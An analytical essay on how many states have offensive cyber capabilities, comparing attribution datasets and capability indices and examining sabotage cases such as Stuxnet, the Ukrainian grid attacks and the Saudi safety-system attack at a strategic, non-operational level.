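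Security companies find much of what victims miss, but mainly on their own customers' machines. The Slovak company ESET, for example, bases its reports mostly on data that its products send back. Most of the companies that name attackers are American. In EuRepoC's data for 2023, US firms made 59 attributions, Russian firms eight, and Israeli and Slovak firms seven each.

The customer base of security companies matters most for exposing quiet operations. Hackers who steal and publish data often announce the theft themselves, as they did in 48 per cent of such cases in 2023. Intruders who only want to stay inside a network have no reason to announce it, and security companies disclosed 60 per cent of those break-ins. A state that spies on organisations without a well-known security supplier therefore runs much less risk of exposure.

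The gap in coverage favours Western services, which mostly hack targets outside the West, though non-Western companies can fill part of it. In 2023, for example, Kaspersky published details of Operation Triangulation. Fendorf recorded in the Council's tracker that the operation used four zero-days. A few more companies like Kaspersky, with customers in other parts of the world, would probably change the rankings.

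Recorded Future acknowledges that the most capable states invest heavily in avoiding detection, and that many more countries than it tracks "almost certainly" engage in cyber espionage. The Dyadic dataset project made some effort to correct the imbalance, and its second version has more American incidents than earlier collections. The project also had help from US Army Cyber Command and other parts of the American government, which it describes as a bias it cannot remove.

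### Late attribution and proxies

Operations that become public often do so only months after they begin. For those that EuRepoC recorded in 2023, the average delay between the first break-in and public disclosure was two months for disruption, 7.7 months for data theft and 12.8 months for break-ins without known misuse. Attribution took ten months on average, and fifteen when the attackers had used a zero-day. The most recent year in any dataset will therefore undercount operations, especially those by better attackers. The true average delays are longer than these figures, which leave out operations that nobody has discovered yet.

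A single entry can also represent a lot of activity. In 2023 the FBI disrupted Snake, a Russian malware network that, as Fendorf noted, had operated in some form for at least twenty years and was active in more than fifty countries. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes a similar problem with China. Reports on Chinese hacking often cover a whole campaign that exploits one flaw in a widely used product but do not name the victims, so EuRepoC has to record hundreds of possible break-ins as one operation.

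Some first attributions are wrong. In 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate seemed to have attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, and French intelligence came to suspect Russia only months later. Other operations look like the work of private activists but turn out to have a government behind them. NoName057(16), a group that floods European websites with traffic, appeared in March 2022, and analysts at first took it for pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners stated that an organisation created on behalf of the Kremlin had set up the group. According to the governments' advisory, which Rottinger and colleagues summarise, employees of that organisation helped develop the group's software, funded its servers and chose targets.

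Such proxies distort the number of operations more than the number of states. EuRepoC recorded 115 operations of Russian origin in 2023 but assigned only 32 to the state or its affiliates, and NoName057(16) was prominent among the rest. Counting its attacks as state operations would raise Russia's total considerably without adding a country to the list. For a less active government, the classification of one proxy can determine whether the country is listed at all. In 2025, for example, pro-Algerian hackers leaked personal and financial data on millions of Moroccans. Whether Algeria counts as a state that runs disruptive operations depends on what, if anything, its government had to do with the hackers, which outsiders do not know.

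### What silence means

Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, argue that cyber conflict can be counted despite its secrecy, because attackers have to enter other people's networks and their language, malware and motives often reveal who they are. They accept that failed attempts and intrusions still in progress are difficult or impossible to observe. Their argument is strong for operations that do visible harm but much weaker for espionage, because the victim of a good operation does not know about it.

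A state can run many cyber operations without being publicly exposed. Suppose each operation has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. A state that has run five operations then has about a 59 per cent chance of never having been exposed (0.9⁵), and one that has run twenty has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰). If a more careful service faces only a 2 per cent risk per operation, its chance after twenty operations is about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰), which is higher than the less careful state's chance after five.

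Assuming that each operation is exposed independently probably overstates how easy these states are to catch. A service tends to reuse tools and servers, so one discovery may expose several of its operations at once. For the same average risk of exposure per operation, this clustering raises the chance that none is exposed.

The same arithmetic shows why nobody can work back from 34 to the true total. If twelve minor states have appeared in the data, and every minor state with hackers has run five operations, then a 10 per cent risk of exposure per operation implies about 29 such states (12/0.41), while a 2 per cent risk implies about 125. To measure the real risk, researchers would need to know about the operations that nobody exposed.

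The finding that operations are concentrated among a few states is more reliable, at least for publicly known operations. The big four are at or near the top of all three datasets. The datasets draw on many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but one would have to discard most of the public record to get a different ranking.

It is much less certain that the big four also run most of the operations that stay hidden. They account for 77 per cent of the operations in the Council's data, and other states account for 23 per cent. If other states' operations were less than about 30 per cent as likely to become public as the big four's (23/77 ≈ 0.30), the big four's share of all operations, public and hidden, would be under half. A gap that wide is quite plausible for the United States and its closest allies, because their services are skilled and their own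 companies do much of the reporting.

A lack of public reports is better evidence when the operations are destructive, because people notice when thousands of their computers stop working and usually call in outside help. If 90 per cent of destructive operations became public, a state that had carried out two would have only a 1 per cent chance of keeping both hidden (0.1²). The victim may still blame the wrong country, and sabotage can pass for an accident, as Stuxnet did at first. But it would take an implausible number of such mistakes to hide dozens of states that regularly carry out destructive operations. In his Hear This Idea interview, Smeets describes a gap between the number of states with cyber commands and the number that have carried out effect operations. Restraint may explain part of that gap, but poor reporting is unlikely to explain most of it.

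## How experts rate national capabilities, and why the counts disagree

Three organisations have attempted to judge from public evidence how much damage a state could do if it tried, which lists of units and exposed operations don't show. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) rates offensive cyber capability alone, and in 2022 it judged that 25 of 60 states could launch some kind of effect operation. The Belfer Center at Harvard and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London rate "cyber power", which also covers areas such as a state's defences, technology industry and diplomacy. The ratings differ sharply for some states, mostly because they measure different things.

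### What governments declare and what outsiders perceive

*The Cyber Arms Watch*, the HCSS survey of May 2022, gives each state two scores from 0 to 5. The declared score reflects what a government officially discloses. A strategy that mentions an existing offensive capability earns a 3, and a 5 requires details such as units, manpower and budget. The perceived score comes from outsiders, including foreign intelligence services, prosecutors, security companies and the press. On this scale, a state gets a 1 for having or using spyware and a 2 if it seems to be working on an offensive capability. A 3 means it has launched some form of effect operation or could do so. A 4 means it has made such operations part of its military structure and uses them for strategic ends, if only as a deterrent. A 5 means outsiders believe it has carried out several successful effect operations and has proved that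 it can destroy systems.

Seven states have a perceived score of 5: the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Australia and France have a 4, and another 16 have a 3 or 3.5, so 25 states score at least 3. The results table omits two of the 60 states, Japan and Ethiopia. Japan has a zero on both scales in the text, so only Ethiopia could add to either total.

Official statements are a poor guide to perceived ability. In the table, 21 states declare an existing offensive capability (a score of 3 or more), but outsiders rate only 11 of them at level 3 or above. Outsiders give the same rating to 14 states that disclose little or nothing, including Russia, Iran, Turkey and Vietnam. A list compiled from government documents would miss more than half of the states that outsiders consider capable, and nearly half of the states on it would be ones that outsiders think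 are still working on a capability.

HCSS labels 15 states as declaring more than outsiders perceive. Ten of them belonged to NATO at the time, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The two scales measure different things, so the gap is not evidence of boasting. Brazil has a declared score of 5, the same as the United States, because it has published a lot of detail, not because it claims to be as strong. Croatia is among the 15 because it stated an aspiration and outsiders credit it with nothing. Western security companies also publish little about friendly services, so the perceived scores of some allies may be too low.

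HCSS acknowledges that Western sources report mostly on hostile operations, which raises the perceived scores of the West's adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). China's profile takes up fourteen pages, compared with one for Morocco. The scoring rule makes the problem worse because the highest rating from any single source sets a state's score. If one source in twenty overrates the state it describes, a state with five sources has a 23 per cent chance of too high a score (1 − 0.95⁵), and a state with twenty sources has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰).

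A score of 3 can mean little. Armenia got one from a 2020 report that state-sponsored hackers had flooded Azerbaijani websites with traffic, and from an article about allegations that it supported hacking groups. This rule also doesn't discount old evidence. Argentina's 2, for example, rests on reports from 2011 and 2013. HCSS warns that it designed the survey to measure openness, not the quality of any state's programme, so the 25 is best treated as a generous upper estimate of the states that outsiders had some reason to think capable.

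HCSS has since revised the survey. It describes the newer edition as having seven levels instead of six and separating tactical from strategic effects. The survey now covers almost 60 countries and includes data from the consultancy PwC and the security company Volexity. The totals of 7, 25 and 15 use the 2022 scale, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the new one.

### Ratings of "cyber power"

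Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, ranked 30 states for the Belfer Center on how well they pursue eight objectives by cyber means. The objectives include destroying an adversary's infrastructure and gathering foreign intelligence, but also defending national networks, shaping technical standards and making money. For each objective, the team averaged a state's capability indicators on a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplied the result by an intent score between 0 and 1. The index adds up the eight products:

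cyber power = C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + C₈I₈

The score for each objective is capability multiplied by intent, so a state with a capability of 60 and an intent of 0.5 gets 30 points. A very capable state therefore gets few points for an objective it does not seem to want.

The team's measure of intent favoured states that acknowledge their capabilities. For destructive operations, the team used five yes-or-no questions. Three were about whether military plans, the military cyber unit and an intelligence agency acknowledge a destructive capability, one was about whether the objective appears in more than one national strategy, and only one was about an actual attack. Britain, which talks openly about its capability, came first.

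The capability scores for destructive operations are even stranger, with Brazil 9th of the 30 states, Britain 16th and Israel 23rd. One of the index's indicators is the number of publicly acknowledged military cyber staff, which the team had to estimate for nine states. The team also could not measure how sophisticated an attack was. Voo and colleagues concede that the index will under-rank secretive states, and they suspect China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular of hiding what they can do.

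Changes in rank do not show how fast capability spreads. Between the 2020 and 2022 editions of the National Cyber Power Index, Iran rose from 22nd to 10th, Ukraine from 29th to 12th and Vietnam from 20th to 8th. Vietnam's capability hardly changed, but its rank for intent rose from 16th to 3rd. Voo and colleagues explain that such changes are relative and depend on what has become public. The 2022 edition also added an eighth objective, making money, on which only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored. Schneier (2020), in *Ranking National Cyber Power*, welcomed the original index but thought people should debate its criteria and methodology. The Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025) rates governments' strategies instead, and its foreword refers to the 2022 index as a past project.

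The IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assessed 15 states in seven categories, including offensive capability, and sorted them into three tiers instead of giving them numerical scores. A state needed world-leading strengths in every category for the top tier and in some categories for the middle one. Only the United States reached the top tier. Breaking Defense lists the seven middle-tier states as China, Russia, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Israel. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Iran, North Korea, Japan and India were in the bottom tier. The remaining three states, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, must also have been in the bottom tier.

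This method penalises states that attack well but defend badly. National Technology News' *UK 'second tier' cyberpower* reports that the institute thought China and Russia excelled at offence but that weaker defences held them back. A second volume in 2023 covered ten more states, and none reached the top tier. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine* reports that the institute found Germany and the Netherlands the strongest of the ten, partly because partners such as the United States make up for gaps in their intelligence and offensive operations. This may fairly reflect how allies work together, but a good rating doesn't show what either country could do alone.

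### Israel, the Netherlands and North Korea

HCSS gives Israel the highest possible perceived score, and the IISS places it in the second tier. In the Belfer Center's index, Israel ranked 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, behind New Zealand and Singapore, partly because it discloses little and partly because the index rewards activities such as taking part in standards bodies. Even for destructive operations alone, Israel ranks 9th, one place behind the Netherlands. That ranking is hard to believe, given Israel's reported role in Stuxnet and the lack of any independent deployment by the Dutch command.

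The Netherlands has the opposite profile. It came 5th and then 6th in the Belfer index, but HCSS gives it a perceived score of 2, meaning outsiders see it as still developing an offensive capability. Neither rating shows the gap between its skilled intelligence service and its little-used military command, because a single national score either averages the two or ignores one.

North Korea gets a 5 from HCSS but shares the bottom tier of the IISS with Malaysia and Indonesia. The foreword to the Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (2020) defends this kind of low rating, arguing that people instinctively see North Korea as a cyber power although it is weak in many key areas. In the 2022 index, North Korea ranks first of the 30 states for making money and last for defending its own networks. A low overall score is reasonable as a measure of which country benefits most from digital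 technology, but misleading as a measure of which countries can hurt others. By Nye's argument, an attacker even benefits from having few networks to defend.

### What Smeets would look at instead

Smeets gives such indices little weight. In his Hear This Idea interview, he said that some common criteria "mean very little to me", such as whether a state has a cyber command, whether it has offered its cyber capabilities to NATO and how it places in international exercises. A government can meet all three without ever breaking into a hostile network.

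He pays more attention to whether a unit may operate in peacetime, because a unit that must wait for a war spends most of its time on other work. He also looks at the size of its cyber range. Many European ranges cost a few million and can reproduce real networks only to a very limited extent, whereas the US Army is investing a billion in one. His other main indicator is how closely the military works with the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Force combines the two, which gives its staff daily operations to learn from and a reason not to leave for private companies.

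These indicators seem better chosen than the Belfer Center's, but they work mainly for democracies. One can look up a Dutch or German unit's legal mandate, but not a North Korean one's. They also measure preparation rather than results. Smeets would most like detailed reports by security companies on particular operations, but notes that such reports on Western states have become rare over the past decade. Even a good report may understate an attacker's ability, because a service like the NSA will use the simplest technique that works and save its best ones for harder targets.

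### The counts side by side

| What the count includes | States | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military cyber forces, including purely defensive ones | 61 | 2018 | Blessing |
| Cyber commands with a mission to disrupt or destroy | more than 40 | 2022 | Smeets |
| States suspected of sponsoring any cyber operation | 34 | 2005 to 2022 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| States that outsiders judge able to launch some effect operation | 25 of 60 rated | 2022 | *The Cyber Arms Watch* |
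| States that outsiders believe have repeatedly caused damage | 7 of 60 rated | 2022 | *The Cyber Arms Watch* |

The count drops from 61 to just over 40 because Smeets uses a stricter definition. The lower figure counts armed forces that have orders to attack and doesn't measure how many are able to.

The two totals are close largely by accident, and the lower one, 34, does not reflect a real drop, since many states could be on one list and not the other. Lebanon and Ethiopia, for example, are on the Council's list, but Blessing found no military cyber force in either. A state can spy through civilian agencies or hired hackers without a military command, and a state whose command has never carried out an operation will not appear among the sponsors.

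Espionage probably explains most of the difference between the Council's count of 34 states and HCSS's count of 25. Lebanon, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Vietnam are all on the Council's list, but only Vietnam has a perceived score of 3 or more from HCSS. Mexico has a 1, the level for spyware. HCSS also gives a 3 to states that it thinks could launch an effect operation but have not, so removing the states that only spy from the Council's list would not produce HCSS's 25.

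The fall from 25 states to 7 matters most for the dispute over barriers, and it has several causes. Level 3 includes Armenia's traffic-flooding attacks, so some of the 18 states that drop out may never have had a destructive capability. Others may have one but hold back, and Australia and France, at level 4, are the most likely examples. HCSS thinks most states either can so far only gather intelligence, have not made an offensive capability work within their armed forces, or face serious technical, legal or institutional obstacles. The scores don't show which of these explanations apply to any particular state.

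The count of seven could be off by a state or two. It includes all five states that Smeets counts as active, plus Britain and Israel. China's place is somewhat doubtful because EuRepoC linked it to no disruptive operations in 2023, though that is only one year. Ukraine, by contrast, had a perceived score of zero in May 2022, but EuRepoC recorded disruptive Ukrainian operations the following year.

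## What known sabotage operations took to carry out

The best-documented attacks on industrial equipment took between a few months and several years to prepare, and most did less harm than the attackers seem to have wanted. Investigators have reconstructed only a handful of them in detail, but these cases are a better guide to the barriers than a count of cyber commands, because we can compare the time, staff and knowledge each attack took with the damage it did.

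### Stuxnet

The Natanz plant in central Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of tall tubes called centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, with further enrichment, a bomb. Stuxnet was designed to slow this work. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), the campaign began under President George W. Bush, code-named Olympic Games, and Barack Obama accelerated it from his first months in office. As Smeets recounts in his Hear This Idea interview, Obama worried about its legality, but it gave him a third option between more diplomacy and an Israeli bombing raid.

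Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years studying the malware's code. His paper *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) showed that it contained two separate attacks. The older and far more complex one interfered with valves to build up gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while feeding the control system recorded readings from normal operation. The later one changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. Langner thinks the attackers avoided wrecking the plant all at once because they wanted centrifuges to wear out early and Iran's engineers to blame themselves. According to Smeets, some of the Iranian scientists did lose their jobs.

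The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant required very detailed knowledge of the plant. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) matched a frequency in the code, 1,064 hertz, to the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges. The malware also searched for two makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed. International inspectors did not know which makes Natanz used, so the attackers seem to have been better informed than the inspectors.

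The attackers also needed somewhere to test the code. Langner argues that they must have used a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have reacted differently. Smeets says that the United States and Israel built a replica of part of the plant with centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya.

At least some of the information came from a spy. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. In that account, the Dutch intelligence service recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz several times as a technician and reported on its computers. The Americans and Israelis adapted the code to what he found, and he carried it in on a USB stick around September 2007. In 2024 the same newspaper described the agent as a Dutch engineer who had brought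 the malware in with a water pump. Langner objected, in SecurityWeek's coverage, that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. The accounts differ on who the agent was and how he brought the code in, but in both the operation depended on someone with access to the plant.

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. These losses were unusual, even though its centrifuges often broke. Officials close to the inspectors put the normal breakage rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or a little over 200 centrifuges every three months for a plant of this size. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out faulty parts.

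Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme vary. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar who studied the costs of the operation, estimates under three months. Langner estimates two years, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* refers to several years. The estimates may differ partly because they compare the plant's output with different baselines. Output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, which suggests a short delay. But it stayed far below what the machines should have produced, and Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram. Attributing that inefficiency to Stuxnet gives a longer delay. Langner doubts that a more violent attack would have delayed Iran much longer, because it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and 5,000 in storage in the summer of 2010.

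A small Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz. Langner estimates that it infected roughly 100,000 computers. The New York Times attributed the escape to a programming error. Langner says this cannot be right, because the infected controllers at Natanz did not contain the part of the malware that infects ordinary computers. He thinks the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant and started infecting its contractors, whose laptops then carried the malware to other customers. This fits an NL Times report that the attackers released the 2009 and 2010 versions at five Iranian suppliers.

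The malware's spread was only partly accidental. It reported each infected machine back to its makers, who must have expected some of those machines to belong to bystanders. They could not recall it, and they lost their remaining contact with it in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers they used.

### The price, and whether it was typical

The best-known argument from this history is in Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), which treats Stuxnet as evidence against the idea that the internet favours attackers and weak states. Two states with excellent intelligence services and nuclear expertise worked for years to use it against a weaker one, and the result was modest and temporary. Lindsay concluded that cyber capabilities add marginally to the power strong states already have over weak ones.

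Slayton estimated the costs to both sides in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). Her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) summarises the estimates, saying that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She gives these figures as orders of magnitude, so the ratio between them is very loose. Both $100 million against $90 million and $900 million against $10 million would fit.

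Most of the cost to both attackers and defenders was skilled labour, as Slayton explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The attackers spent the most on intelligence, because much of the knowledge needed to run a plant is never written down and engineers pass it on in person. At an illustrative cost of $250,000 per specialist per year, $100 million would pay for a hundred specialists for four years.

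De Volkskrant's 2024 investigation produced a much higher figure. According to SecurityWeek, Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA during part of the operation, told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. Prominent security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the amount. Hayden's remark is weak evidence because it reached the public second-hand, and Slayton's range seems safer to use.

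Slayton estimated that the two sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so even a $1 billion operation would have cost a tenth of one year's value. An attacker who cares that much about a target will pay, so she did not conclude that high costs protect anyone.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that Slayton had no good social-science reason for choosing it. Slayton replied that scholars study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, without assuming they were typical. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that the ratio between its attack and defence costs applies elsewhere. Natanz was an isolated plant with no internet connection, and Valeriano points out that it was cheap to protect. A power company with hundreds of connected substations spends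 much more on defence.

Langner raises a more serious objection to the view that sabotage requires a great power. He agrees that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, especially for intelligence and testing. But he estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and an attacker who does not mind being discovered can save that money. Power stations and substations, unlike Natanz, use standard equipment from a few suppliers, which many engineers already understand. Langner therefore expected later attackers to use simpler methods against many ordinary sites at once. He wrote in 2013, before any of the attacks in the table below.

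### Attacks on power and safety systems

| Attack | Known preparation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | at least six months inside the networks | about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | several months at least | part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | about a year or more | two emergency shutdowns of plant equipment, no injuries |
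| Ukraine, April 2022 | about two months or more | defenders stopped it |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | about four months | a power cut of undisclosed size |
| Poland, December 2025 | months at a heating plant, unknown elsewhere | operators lost contact with over 30 sites, no loss of power or heat |

Investigators have linked the four Ukrainian attacks to Sandworm, the unit of Russian military intelligence behind NotPetya. In 2015 it broke into three regional electricity companies through deceptive emails and then spent months learning how their staff worked. On 23 December its operators took over the companies' control screens and switched off substations one after another. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the power cut. Ukrainian substations still had manual switches, so crews drove out and turned the power back on by hand. The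 companies had to work without full remote control for months afterwards.

A year later the same unit attacked a single transmission substation near Kyiv with software that could operate the switches itself. This took more expertise, since the programmers had to know the specialised languages grid equipment uses to communicate, but the power cut was shorter. Smeets writes that the attackers used a known flaw to get past the substation's protective relays (devices that disconnect equipment before it overloads), but Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that this part of the attack had failed because of a programming mistake. In his reconstruction, the attackers caused the blackout hoping that operators would then restore power with the relays disabled, which could have damaged equipment and caused a much longer outage.

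The Saudi attack came closest to endangering lives. It targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant, a separate set of controllers that shuts equipment down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Disabling them would have meant that a fault or a second attack could cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The security company FireEye found that the intruders took almost a year to get from the plant's wider networks to the computer engineers use to program the controllers. They also had to work out how the proprietary controllers communicate, probably by experimenting on a controller of their own. Their code then triggered the controllers' built-in fault checks, and equipment shut down as designed. In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed a 2021 indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

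After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Sandworm prepared to cut Ukraine's power again with a new version of its 2016 software. ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency response team found that the intruders had been in an energy company's network since February at the latest. The programmers had finished the software about two weeks before the attack planned for 8 April. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack and that about two million people would have lost power if it had succeeded. An early notice that reached journalists mentioned that nine substations had been temporarily switched off, but an official later called that statement a mistake. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without access to the company's records.

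The attack that October has had much less publicity, but it matters more for estimating how hard such operations are. The security company Mandiant reported that Sandworm entered another Ukrainian energy company's network around June and caused a power cut on 10 October, during a wave of missile strikes. The attackers used functions of the existing control software instead of writing special software for the grid equipment, and Mandiant thought they might have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. Two days after the power cut, they released a wiper in the company's office network, which destroyed some of the evidence but left enough for investigators to work with. By then Sandworm had at least seven years of practice against Ukrainian grids. Smeets calls this "combat experience" and contrasts it with NATO units that have never run an effect operation outside a training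 range.

The Polish attack most resembles what Langner predicted. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found that many of the energy sites had the same equipment and weak protection, including unchanged factory passwords. The attackers damaged controllers, and grid companies lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. At the heating plant, where the intruders had been stealing information for months, security software blocked the data-wiping malware. The attackers broke into many standard sites fairly easily, but they still lacked, or did not take the time to acquire, something they needed to turn that access into a power cut.

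CERT Polska connected the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's security service, the FSB, whereas ESET suspected Sandworm. Both groups are suspected Russian state hackers. All six attacks in the table come from one country, so they are a narrow basis for claims about what other states could do. Still, no criminal gang or small state has carried out a comparable attack on a power grid since Langner wrote, although he thought it technically possible.

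### Wipers

Erasing data takes far less knowledge than manipulating machinery. Attackers still have to break in and gain administrator privileges, but the same data-erasing program, or wiper, then works on nearly any office computer. Smeets says Russia used unprecedented numbers of wipers in the first months of the 2022 invasion, most of them simple programs written "quick and dirty" for one purpose and then thrown away. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks in Ukraine between 23 February and 8 April, which destroyed files on hundreds of computers at dozens of organisations. The damage was expensive, but organisations with good backups could recover, and the attacks did little to help the Russian army.

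A wiper can do much more damage if the attackers choose the right network. An hour before the invasion, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat, including Ukraine's armed forces. In December 2023 Sandworm wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, and some 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been in Kyivstar's network since at least May. The damage depended more on those seven months of access than on the erasing, which was easier.

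The rate of almost one attack a day exaggerates how fast Russia could work. Security companies found that the attackers had entered some of the victims' networks weeks or months before running the wipers. Russia was using up access it had gained earlier, and outsiders don't know how long that access would take to replace.

### Any target or a chosen one

Smeets's distinction between targeted and untargeted operations explains much of the difference between these cases. He thinks an attacker who does not much care about the victim, the timing or the exact effect can succeed after a single hacking course. Achieving a specific effect on a specific system at a specific time is usually hard. Legal limits make it harder for many Western forces, which must show beforehand that an operation will not harm bystanders. Russia mostly works without that constraint, so an operation that is routine for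 Sandworm might be difficult for a Western command.

Hitting a particular target and striking at a particular time are separate requirements, and few of the known attacks fully met both. The makers of Stuxnet had to hit Natanz but could wait for years. The Russian wipers of 2022 had to go off at about the right time, but almost any Ukrainian ministry or company would do as a target. Suppose an attacker has access to twenty organisations and each attack has a 30 per cent chance of working on the day. If the chances are independent, at least one attack will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.999), but the chance of disabling one particular organisation that day is still only 30 per cent.

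The attack of October 2022 may have met both demands if its coincidence with the missile strikes was deliberate, which Mandiant could not establish. Viasat is a clearer case, since Russia needed that network down at that hour and took it down. Not all the exceptions involve great powers. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a small group opposed to Alexander Lukashenko's government, disrupted Belarus's railways when Russia was moving military supplies over them. Smeets cites the group as a success but now wonders whether it can sustain what it did several years ago.

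### Maschmeyer's trilemma

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offered a more general explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that cyber operations work by subversion. The attacker brings no force of its own and has to make the victim's machines do harm without the victim noticing in time. An operation's usefulness depends on its speed (how little preparation it needs), intensity (how much damage it does) and control (whether it has the intended effects and no others). Improving one tends to make the others worse. A hurried attacker learns less about the system, so the effect is weaker or less predictable. A more damaging attack interferes with more of the system, which raises the risk of discovery or unintended results. Control requires long study and often a smaller effect. Maschmeyer's *Deception and Detection* (2026) also treats creative deception as essential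 to attack.

Stuxnet illustrates a trade-off between reach and control. The first version took years to develop, stayed hidden, and was designed to do limited damage. When its makers wanted more reach, they let later versions spread by themselves, and they lost control of the malware and eventually their secrecy. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid was meant to be more severe than the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, but a crucial part did not work. NotPetya did more damage by spreading automatically, but it also hit Russian companies. The Viasat attack also had effects outside Ukraine, cutting off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The more routine data-wiping attacks of 2022 were fast but did less damage.

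Other cases show that the theory is hard to disprove. The attackers in the Saudi case took their time and still lost control. Maschmeyer can reasonably answer that time is necessary for control but doesn't guarantee it. In that case, neither a slow success nor a slow failure counts against his theory. His three qualities also have no agreed units, so almost any disappointing operation can serve as an example of a trade-off. A fast, severe and precise attack would contradict the theory, but the public record has no clear example.

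The October 2022 power cut comes closest to a counterexample, because Sandworm seems to have worked faster than before and still cut the power. The size of the outage is unknown, so Sandworm may have gained speed by accepting a smaller effect. A simpler explanation is that Sandworm had become more skilled. The trilemma is most convincing when it describes the choices facing one attacker with a given level of skill. Practice and better tools could improve all three qualities at once, making attacks more dangerous even though the trade-offs would remain.

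### Successes that stayed secret

The public record may leave out the best operations, because sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault can remain secret for a long time. Someone uploaded the first version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but researchers took six years to recognise it. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, malware older than Stuxnet that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software, a form of sabotage that leaves no wreckage to investigate. Even the Saudi attackers nearly went unnoticed. Engineers took the first shutdown, in June 2017, for a mechanical fault and discovered the malware only after a second one in August.

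The objection holds for slow, disguised sabotage. Outsiders discover such operations mostly when something goes wrong, so the known cases probably make the attackers look clumsier than they are. The Ukrainian government and the large technology companies also publish much less about the war in Ukraine now than they did in its first months, according to Smeets.

Failures are also missing from the record, which biases it in the opposite direction. Slayton points out that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, although these are part of the cost. When she asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in usually took, she learned that nobody counted them. If a service abandons an operation after two years because it could not get in or find the right engineer, that operation never appears in any dataset. Nobody knows whether hidden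 failures outnumber hidden successes, but they probably do, because these operations fail so often.

Blackouts are also hard to keep secret, and long unexplained ones are rare enough that engineers investigate them. The successful operations most likely to remain unknown are therefore subtle ones, like the first version of Stuxnet, carried out by patient services with excellent intelligence. If more of these come to light, they will raise estimates of what the United States, Israel or Russia can do. They would be weaker evidence that a state with a new cyber command but no such intelligence service could carry out sabotage.

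## What studies of cyber commands say is hard to build

Studies of cyber commands suggest that governments find experienced staff and legal permission to operate harder to get than software or money. The best known is Smeets's *No Shortcuts*, in which he draws on interviews with officials to explain why so many states have set up commands and so few have used them. According to American University's *Book Review*, Smeets found seven states that had carried out effect operations, the same seven to which HCSS gave its highest perceived score. (Nakayama's list of five active states leaves out Britain and Israel.)

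Smeets divides what a command needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure (PETIO). He thinks people matter most and exploits perhaps least. PETIO is a checklist that doesn't specify how many developers or how large a cyber range a state needs, so nobody can use it to predict which states will succeed. It is more useful for correcting the idea that a cyber weapon is a piece of code that a state either has or lacks.

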